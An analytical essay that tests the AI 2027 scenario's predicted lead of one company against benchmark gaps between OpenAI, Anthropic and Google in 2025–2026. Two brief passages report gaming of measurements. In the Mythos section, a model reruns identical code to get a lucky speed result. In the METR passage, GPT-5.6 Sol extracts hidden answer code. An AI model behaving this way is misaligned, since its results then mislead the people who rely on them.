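Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 on 12 February, a week after these launches. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised that figure to about 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 0–2 month lead between the top American companies covered the period to the end of 2025, so it did not include the February models.

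They did not say how they had measured the lead or which company they thought was ahead. The ECI allows a check. For every day of 2025, take the distance between the leader, whichever company that was, and its nearest rival:

| Distance between first and second | Days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2 months or less | 135 |
| 2 to 3 months | 211 |
| More than 3 months | 19 |

The average gap is 2.2 months. By this measure "0–2 months" is a little too low, because the gap was over two months on most days, though only just over on some. On 50 days in the spring it was 2.1 months, which would fall below two if scores were rising at the 15 points a year that Epoch estimated in December 2025. The 19 days above three months were all in January, before DeepSeek-R1 and more than two months before AI 2027 came out. No day after that reached the bottom of the predicted range, so the authors were right to mark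 their prediction as a miss.

AI 2027 looks more accurate when leads are measured by how long rivals took to match the leading model. Google DeepMind took 104 days to pass o1 and 103 to pass GPT-5, or 3.4 months each time. Anthropic took 126 days to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, although Opus 4.6 had come within a tenth of a point after 56 days. By this measure, OpenAI's leads matched the low end of AI 2027's 3–9 months, but Google's two leading models stayed ahead for only 16 and 23 days.

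AI 2027 has one company in front throughout, and OpenAI came close to that in 2025, holding first place on about nine days in ten. The scenario also depends on that company being so far ahead that nobody else has anything like its best model, and OpenAI never had that large a lead after January. It held first place for so long because it released models often. It released five of the seven models that led at some point between April and December, and it retook first place from Gemini 3 after three weeks.

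OpenAI's two-month lead amounted to about two months of progress at the normal pace of research, because Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the speed-up at the end of 2025 was roughly what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The same lead would amount to far more progress at the research speeds of the scenario's late 2027.

In the scenario, OpenBrain also gets ahead partly by building and using much larger datacenters. In the same grading, the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It described its uncertainty as extremely wide, because companies no longer disclose how much computing power they use. If the estimate is right, no company in 2025 had used the computing advantage that starts OpenBrain's lead.

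The gap between companies could still have been larger among their internal models. A reader of the grading suggested that customers were by then getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them, whereas AI 2027 had seemed to imply at least four months. One of the authors appears to have replied, agreeing and apologizing for leaving this out. The reader admitted to speculating, and the evidence was thin, mainly the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI had taken about four months to release o3 after announcing it. But if the wait had shrunk to a month by the end of 2025, the public scores for that autumn are a reasonable guide to who was ahead.

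### Ahead in different areas

The same reader made the more basic argument that no company was in the lead any more, because the companies had concentrated on different things and "are ahead in different areas". If so, a single score would measure something that doesn't matter much, and the authors' figure of 0–2 months would be as misleading as their 3–9 months.

Several sources from December 2025 support this. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2025) collected results and users' opinions in the days after the model's launch. He recommended using Claude Opus 4.5 for most questions other than coding, comparing it with GPT-5.2 for coding, and choosing between GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think for very hard problems. The models' order also varies among the scores he gathered, as it does among the figures in *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI,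 and in Fortune's report on the launch.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2025 scores | 152.0 | 154.0 | 149.9 |
| ECI, September 2026 scores | 153.3 | 153.1 | 150.0 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 73 | 73 | 70 |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 70.9% | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| SWE-bench, on the benchmark's own site | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
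| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong guesses) | −4 | 13 | 10 |

OpenAI's best result here is on GDPval, a test that OpenAI designed and ran. Judges compare a model's work with a professional's, and the percentages are how often they rated the model's work at least as good. In Artificial Analysis's own version of the test, GPT-5.2 was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. Some of the other differences are too small to show who is ahead. On a test of graduate-level science, for example, R&D World reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

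METR's time horizons, which Epoch published alongside its December 2025 scores, give a different history of the year. On the central estimates, OpenAI led on 247 days of 2025, Anthropic on 91 and xAI on 27, and Google never led. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three weeks behind o1 on the ECI, had a time horizon of 56 minutes, compared with 39 for o1. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimates are very uncertain, with a range of about 2 to 20 hours for Opus 4.5. They also don't include Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, which could change who led in the last few weeks.

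OpenAI was first for about two-thirds of the year on METR's measure and nine-tenths on the ECI, which is hard to explain if no company was ahead in general, so the reader overstated the case. But the complaint is correct about margins of this size, because when the leader is two months ahead on average, a rival that has worked harder on one skill can easily be ahead on that skill.

AI research is the skill that matters most in a comparison with OpenBrain. The closest thing to a test of it in 2025 was RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. According to Epoch's survey review, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at the end of 2024 with 0.61, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro held it a year later with 1.13 on five of the seven problems, so OpenAI did not hold it at either date. Epoch thought that Anthropic's Opus 4.5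 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini's score if anyone had tested them.

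## Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026

In late February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were within about six weeks of each other on public scores. But on 24 February Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April and said it would not put it on general sale.

The episode resembles AI 2027 more closely than anything in 2025 did. Anthropic had a model well ahead of its own products, used it internally, and kept it from almost everyone else because it was dangerous. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's official reason for holding back Agent-2 is the same.

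Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, explains that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because attackers could use that skill as easily as defenders, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of organizations that maintain important software, under a program named Project Glasswing. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) names Microsoft and Apple among them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict access.

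The partners could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, so Anthropic was the only company that could use it for AI research, as OpenBrain does with its best models. But Anthropic was much less secretive than OpenBrain. In AI 2027, only a few hundred people know what Agent-2 can do when it is new. Anthropic gave Mythos to government testers and published a 244-page description of it six weeks after Anthropic employees first used the model.

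### How much better it was

Anthropic compared Mythos with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and with the standard versions of OpenAI's and Google's best public models. These are some of the results.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (hard software faults) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82% | 65.4% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
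| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| US Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Mythos beat the best listed competitor in 17 of the 18 comparisons Anthropic published. Its median lead in those 17 was 13.1 percentage points. Its largest lead was on GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a very long input, where it scored 80.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%. Its largest lead on a programming test was about 20 points, on SWE-bench Pro. On the olympiad, Mythos scored far higher than Opus 4.6 but only slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which means much of the improvement was catching up with GPT-5.4.

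The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own cybersecurity tests on Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos could successfully attack a well-protected one.

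METR also tested Mythos before the announcement, and its time-horizon measure shows a smaller jump. Globaia's chart of METR's results shows 17 hours, probably for Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives 14 hours for Opus 4.6, and had expected about 40 for Mythos. METR's estimates are less reliable at that length, so the chart may understate the improvement. METR also measures the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that length had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and including Mythos shortens the doubling time only to 4 months.

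Outside testers gave Mythos an unpublished machine-learning problem to test its ability to do AI research. It rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Judging from how people did on a simplified version of the task, an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the insights Mythos found. However, Mythos judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic saw similar faults in daily use. After one task to speed up code, Mythos ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

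### What the public scores showed

Anthropic appeared to be falling behind on the public index. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March with an ECI of 158.55, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.1 months behind it when Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, on 16 April. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which led Opus 4.7 by 4.9 months, the largest lead on the index since January 2025.

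Epoch had not scored Mythos, but the writer Ramez Naam estimated its ECI by converting scores from Anthropic's index of its own models. He got about 161, which Todd says is probably slightly too high. Adding that estimate to the September 2026 scores gives a very different view of April.

| Comparison | Released models only | Including Mythos at 161 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, against GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI ahead by 3.1 months | Anthropic ahead by 2.1 months |
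| 23 April, against GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI ahead by 4.9 months | OpenAI ahead by 0.6 months |
| 23 April, against standard GPT-5.5 | OpenAI ahead by 2.3 months | Anthropic ahead by 2.0 months |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 Pro may be fairer, because Mythos was also expensive. Todd reports that Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor.

The estimate is rough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubts that the conversion means much. Anthropic warns that its index has few tests and models in common with Epoch's, and scores from different editions of Epoch's index aren't exactly comparable. But an error of a point or two would not change the conclusion that the public index left out a model better than Anthropic's best product. The estimated gap is about 5 points, which is more than four months of progress at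 the normal pace.

Customers also had to wait longer than they had in 2025. By the end of that year, a company may have had its best coding model for as little as a month before selling it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for 105 days (three and a half months) before the public could buy Claude Fable 5, a model of similar general ability. But Anthropic says Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

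### How long the advantage lasted

If Naam's estimate is about right, GPT-5.5 Pro matched Mythos in general ability on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and 58 days (1.9 months) after its staff got the first version. OpenAI must also have been close to finishing GPT-5.5 at the time of the announcement, so the gap between the two companies' best internal models was probably smaller than the 2.1-month distance on 7 April. On general ability, then, Anthropic's lead was shorter than the three months that AI 2027 requires.

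Cybersecurity is harder to judge. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos in April. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. These results suggest that Anthropic's lead lasted about two weeks.

But AISI's April results came from an early version of Mythos. A newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

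Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score, using a version of the ECI method. The version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because GPT-5.5 came out half a month later, the gap between the two models was about three and a half months of progress on the trend. Epoch found that the early version of Mythos was about level with GPT-5.5, which explains why some people thought OpenAI had already caught up.

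*How good is Mythos?*, from the newsletter pointestimate, pooled several cybersecurity tests and put Mythos only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, far less than Epoch AI's 7 months. Its best evidence was CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, in which case the test can't show a large gap between them. Epoch's estimate is probably closer to the truth because much of it comes from newer and harder tests, but the two intervals overlap, and Mythos's real lead over the trend could easily be under three months.

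Epoch's tests mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos's advantage in finding new ones is less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

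On 11 June Epoch still judged Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. In May OpenAI had offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, but Axios did not describe it as more capable. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July, 93 days (3.1 months) after the Mythos announcement. Judging by release dates, OpenAI therefore probably took at least that long to match Mythos on this skill. Together with the distance of three and a half months, this puts Anthropic's lead just inside AI 2027's range, but AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a lead of that size in AI research.

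METR's tests come closer to that, but they don't show when OpenAI caught up. METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40, which would put the model behind Mythos. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which would put it far ahead. METR considered neither figure reliable, but thought from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

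### Why Mythos was so good

Anthropic could see that its progress had sped up. It tracks its models with an internal index that uses Epoch's method and hundreds of tests, most of them private. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones, and the second was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the first line ended. The result has large error bars because few of the tests were hard enough for Mythos. Todd reads a later version of the index as showing about six months of progress in two months.

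One explanation, based on Naam's conversion, is that Anthropic was catching up. Claude models had usually scored below OpenAI's, so a large jump for Anthropic could leave Mythos only narrowly ahead and the industry as a whole on its existing trend. Todd suggests the results may also differ because Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Anthropic may really have pulled ahead on the skills that matter most for automating AI research.

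Mythos may also simply be larger. Todd infers from its price that it is about five times the size of the previous model. A company can't increase the size of its models fivefold every few months, so the increase would bring forward some future progress without making the following models arrive any sooner. Rivals with similar datacenters could scale up their models in the same way.

Anthropic's own explanation is better training. The company interviewed the people responsible and concluded that human researchers had made the important advances without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to prove publicly, because it doesn't want to reveal the advances, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Better training doesn't rule out a larger model. Todd also allows that AI may be learning general skills that make long tasks much easier.

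Anthropic would most resemble OpenBrain if the explanation were that its earlier models had sped up the research, but Todd doubts this. Anthropic's researchers reported in February that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and even if they were right, that would not be enough to triple the pace of progress. Todd thinks catching up and an unusually large model are the most likely explanations, but he doesn't rule out the others.

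Anthropic added that any acceleration in building Mythos would have come from earlier models, and so would be no evidence about Mythos itself. Greenblatt thinks this argument is backward, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, Mythos should speed it up even more.

### Did Mythos make Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos than with no AI. Their answers varied widely. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was about 4 times. Anthropic says it takes this figure seriously and that it fits the company's own experience.

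Anthropic's AI progress was not necessarily four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Mythos did not increase the supply of chips. Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up was below 2, its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. The company also looked into early reports that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, Mythos had carried out a person's idea.

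Greenblatt makes the strongest objection to the 4x productivity figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what it means. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. If that were true, Greenblatt would expect fully automated coding in a little over a year rather than four years.

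Staff may instead have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to make ten extra charts in an afternoon that would have taken a week by hand, but this does not add a week of useful research. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

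Greenblatt's own guess is that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He has low confidence in both figures, but thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4. He converts it into a research speed-up with a simple formula:

research speed-up = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

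If computing power stays the same, a fourfold labor speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which Mythos doesn't speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. With a labor speed-up of 1.55 times, research would be 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

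The formula also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that it would need a gain ten times larger to double the overall pace. Greenblatt calculates that a labor speed-up of about 5.3 would double the pace, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8. Anthropic's claim implies about 40, ten times the 4 in its survey. Greenblatt's exponents are guesses, and he admits that other plausible values would change his answer a lot, but they seem unlikely to raise it to 40. Either Anthropic has a very different model of AI progress, which he thinks it should publish, or the survey figure doesn't measure what it appears to.

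AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a research speed-up of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Greenblatt's formula gives Anthropic a speed-up of about 1.27 in April 2026 if it uses his own guess, which is somewhat behind the scenario. It gives 2.15, well ahead of the scenario, if the staff's figure is taken literally. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the staff survey, so outsiders could not check which estimate was more accurate.

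## OpenAI and Anthropic from June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos and declining to sell it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as a safer model of the same class, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic and OpenAI then took turns releasing models for the rest of the year. These eight releases most affected which company was in first place.

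| Released | Model | ECI | Intelligence Index soon after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.48 | 64.9 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 161.06 | 59 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 161.59 | 61 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | 66 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 61 |
| By 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | not given | 58 |
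| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | in the top two | 65 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | in the top two | 62 |

The first three ECI scores come from Epoch's data of 1 September, and the next two from a later edition. Artificial Analysis changed its index five times in this period, so the scores in the last column don't form a single series.

### Fable 5 and a flat summer

In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress. That put Anthropic in first place for the first time since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

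Whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro ranks first depends on the edition of the index. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had Fable 5 first, 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead, 161.29 to 161.00, in the data behind Epoch's study of how long models stay in first place, but Fable 5 was ahead in the September data. Neither company had changed its model. These differences are too small to show who was really ahead.

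Anthropic's lead looks much larger without GPT-5.5 Pro, which is expensive to run. Fable 5 was 3.8 points above the standard GPT-5.5, equivalent to a lead of 3.3 months. Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5 with the standard version, which is partly why its index showed a clear winner. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the gap at about five points. Anthropic therefore led by three weeks if GPT-5.5 Pro is counted, or by the three months that AI 2027 requires if it is not.

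Fable 5's scores probably understate what Anthropic had, because they include some answers from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's tests, most of those answers were to science questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5, which outsiders could not test because the company did not release it publicly.

Customers soon lost access to Fable 5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index on 16 June, Fable 5 was still first, with 60 points, but was unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page includes a notice apologizing for the disruption and a later one announcing the model's return. In the meantime, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was the best model on sale by the Intelligence Index, where it led GPT-5.5 by 56 to 55, while GPT-5.5 Pro was the best by the ECI, 3.4 months ahead of Opus 4.8. OpenAI could thus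 have regained first place without releasing anything, although an interruption in sales does not show which company's research was further along.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) placed the model one point below Fable 5, at about a third of the cost, and first on a separate index of coding agents. On the ECI, it was 1.2 months behind Fable 5 and slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's standard models had therefore shrunk from 3.3 months to 1.2 in thirty days.

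Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, cost less than Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that it scored one point higher than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower than Fable 5. Opus 5's ECI was 0.9 points below Fable 5's. In the September data, OpenAI had no model better than Fable 5 until GPT-6 Astra, which came out 86 days (2.8 months) after Fable 5. That was a long time given that Fable 5's lead over OpenAI's best model was only three weeks.

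The gap stayed small partly because the frontier hardly moved. The highest ECI score rose less than one point, from 161.71 in late April to 162.48 at the end of August, when the normal pace would have added five. By 27 August the best public model was 2.5 points below Epoch's trend line and close to the bottom of the range Epoch expected. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has been speeding up since the start of 2026. Public models showed no sign that either company was doing the same that summer.

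### Fable 5.1 against GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models two days apart. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured and five points above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model."

Epoch also ranked Astra first, with a score of 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. That is a lead of 1.7 months, though because both scores are rounded, it could be from about 0.9 to 2.6 months. Artificial Analysis at first ranked Astra below Fable 5.1. Its *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page gave the model 61 points on the version of the index then in use, five fewer than Fable 5.1 and no more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

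Some of the disagreement comes from how mathematics was tested. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's separate mathematics score, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering. The Intelligence Index had no test devoted to mathematics, so Astra's greatest strength did little to raise its score on that index.

Over the next eight weeks Artificial Analysis replaced many of its tests, and the ranking reversed.

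| Version | In use from | Main changes | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | before September | none | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | adds AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, drops GPQA Diamond | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | by 9 September | harder Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench-AA replaces a banking test | 53 | 53 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | adds FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, drops GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 50 | 57 |

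Fable 5.1 went from five points ahead to seven points behind. Scores fell overall because the new tests were harder, so points aren't equivalent across versions, but the ranking did change.

Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back updates to keep the index stable during the summer's launches, but then made version 4.2 as an interim change because the frontier was moving so fast. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. Different companies led on the two tests it added. AA-Briefcase gives a model several weeks' worth of linked office tasks with thousands of files, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 did best on it. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, and Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of the questions, compared with 26.2% for Fable 5.1.

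A change in the index's weights probably helped Astra more. GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of OpenAI's test of professional tasks, counted for 20% of the index in June but only 10% by version 4.3. Astra did worse on it than GPT-5.6 Sol had. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) noted that Astra took 24 turns per task, while Fable 5.1 took 60. Astra may have scored lower because it stopped working too soon.

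Version 4.3 changed tests that made up only 15% of the index, but this erased Fable 5.1's remaining two-point lead. Artificial Analysis moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the whole index. AutomationBench-AA tests business tasks that involve several applications, and a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. Astra fully completed 41.6% of these tasks without violations, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1.

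Version 5 then removed the professional tasks on which Astra's scores had dropped, along with SciCode, a scientific programming test on which Fable 5.1 was stronger. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 15% of the new index to FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, and another 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. In Anthropic's own comparison, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 42.8% to 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 68.1% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, these two tests account for about four points of Astra's seven-point lead.

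The later versions of the index are more likely to be right, because companies can train for public tests and these versions rely more on private questions or answers. The private share doubled to 40% in version 4.2 and reached 60% in version 5. Epoch's ranking also puts Astra ahead, as version 5 does. OpenAI was probably ahead in general ability from 3 September, by one to two months, even though the best-known commercial index showed it behind and then level.

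By 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index with 58 points to Astra's 57, so Anthropic had matched Astra within 54 days. The one-point lead means little, because Fable 5.1 scored one point lower on the same index at its highest effort setting than at the setting below.

When the two models were tied with scores of 53, Astra used about 27,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. That difference would matter to a company like OpenBrain, which gets much of its research done by running hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model at once. If two companies have equally good models and similar chips, the one whose model needs a third as many tokens per task can get more work done. The advantage would be smaller if Astra needs more computing power per token, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size.

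### The standings at the end of the year

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and by the middle of the month it was first on the Intelligence Index, with 65 points according to Artificial Analysis's page for the model. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, placed GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra and just above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

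There is no established way to convert these points into months. The best score on version 5 rose from GPT-6 Astra's 57 to Fable 5.2's 65 in about two and a half months. At that pace, which is only a rough guide, Anthropic's three-point lead equaled about one month of progress.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was a large improvement on Fable 5.1. It scored 15 points higher on version 5, while OpenAI gained five points between its two Astra models in about the same time. About half of Anthropic's gain only closed its gap with OpenAI, because Fable 5.1 had been well behind Astra on version 5. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

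Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models both in Hong's test of real office work and on Epoch's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported results from 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, and they judged Fable 5.2 clever but expensive.

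GPT-6 Astra had also trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering on Epoch's scores in September. OpenAI's weakness there had lasted through two models and appeared in two unrelated sets of tests, which makes it more credible than most of the differences between these companies. Since programming is a large part of AI research, Anthropic may have been better placed than its overall scores suggest. But in November, GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis's tests of scientific research tasks and robotics, while Fable 5.2 led on physics problems and factual knowledge.

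Anthropic had or shared the highest score at each of these updates to the Intelligence Index from June to November, much as OpenAI led for most of 2025. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank to a point or two in July and disappeared in September. On the tests that Artificial Analysis adopted later, Anthropic was already behind OpenAI by September.

### Two unreleased models and one famous problem

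In the autumn, public scores were a better guide to what each company had than they had been in April. Anthropic still kept Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of its best model, for approved users, but it was hardly more capable on ordinary work. It scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of April 2026, so OpenAI can have had the finished model for at most about four months before launch.

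The best evidence from this period about the models still in development, which neither fact covers, is a result in theoretical computer science that both companies reached in October.

The result concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Given a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false, the task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but all of them still took exponential time, meaning the exponent grew in proportion to n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could do better. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it.

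OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input.

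Anthropic's model made its discovery on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published its proof, so it can't have worked from that proof. The two results were independent in that sense, but both companies had trained their models on much the same published mathematics and had similar reasons to try famous problems. It is also unclear which company got its result first, because OpenAI's publication date doesn't show whether its model found the proof before or after 16 October.

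The shared result shows that in October 2026 both companies had an AI that could settle a major open question of this kind. That differs from AI 2027, where nobody else has anything like OpenBrain's best internal model. But the result is weaker evidence that the companies were equal than it seems, because two AIs could both solve one problem and still differ greatly in ability.

The formula behind the ECI gives a rough idea of how weak this evidence is. Suppose the better company's model had a 50% chance of solving the problem, and that the problem separates strong models from weak ones as sharply as ARC-AGI does. A rival three months behind would have about a 32% chance, so both companies succeeding would be only about one and a half times as likely if they were level as if one led by three months. A rival nine months behind would have about a 10% chance, so the shared result would be about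 five times as likely if the companies were level. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how sharply a single open problem separates models, but they suggest that the refutations are decent evidence against the top of AI 2027's 3–9 month range and poor evidence against the bottom.

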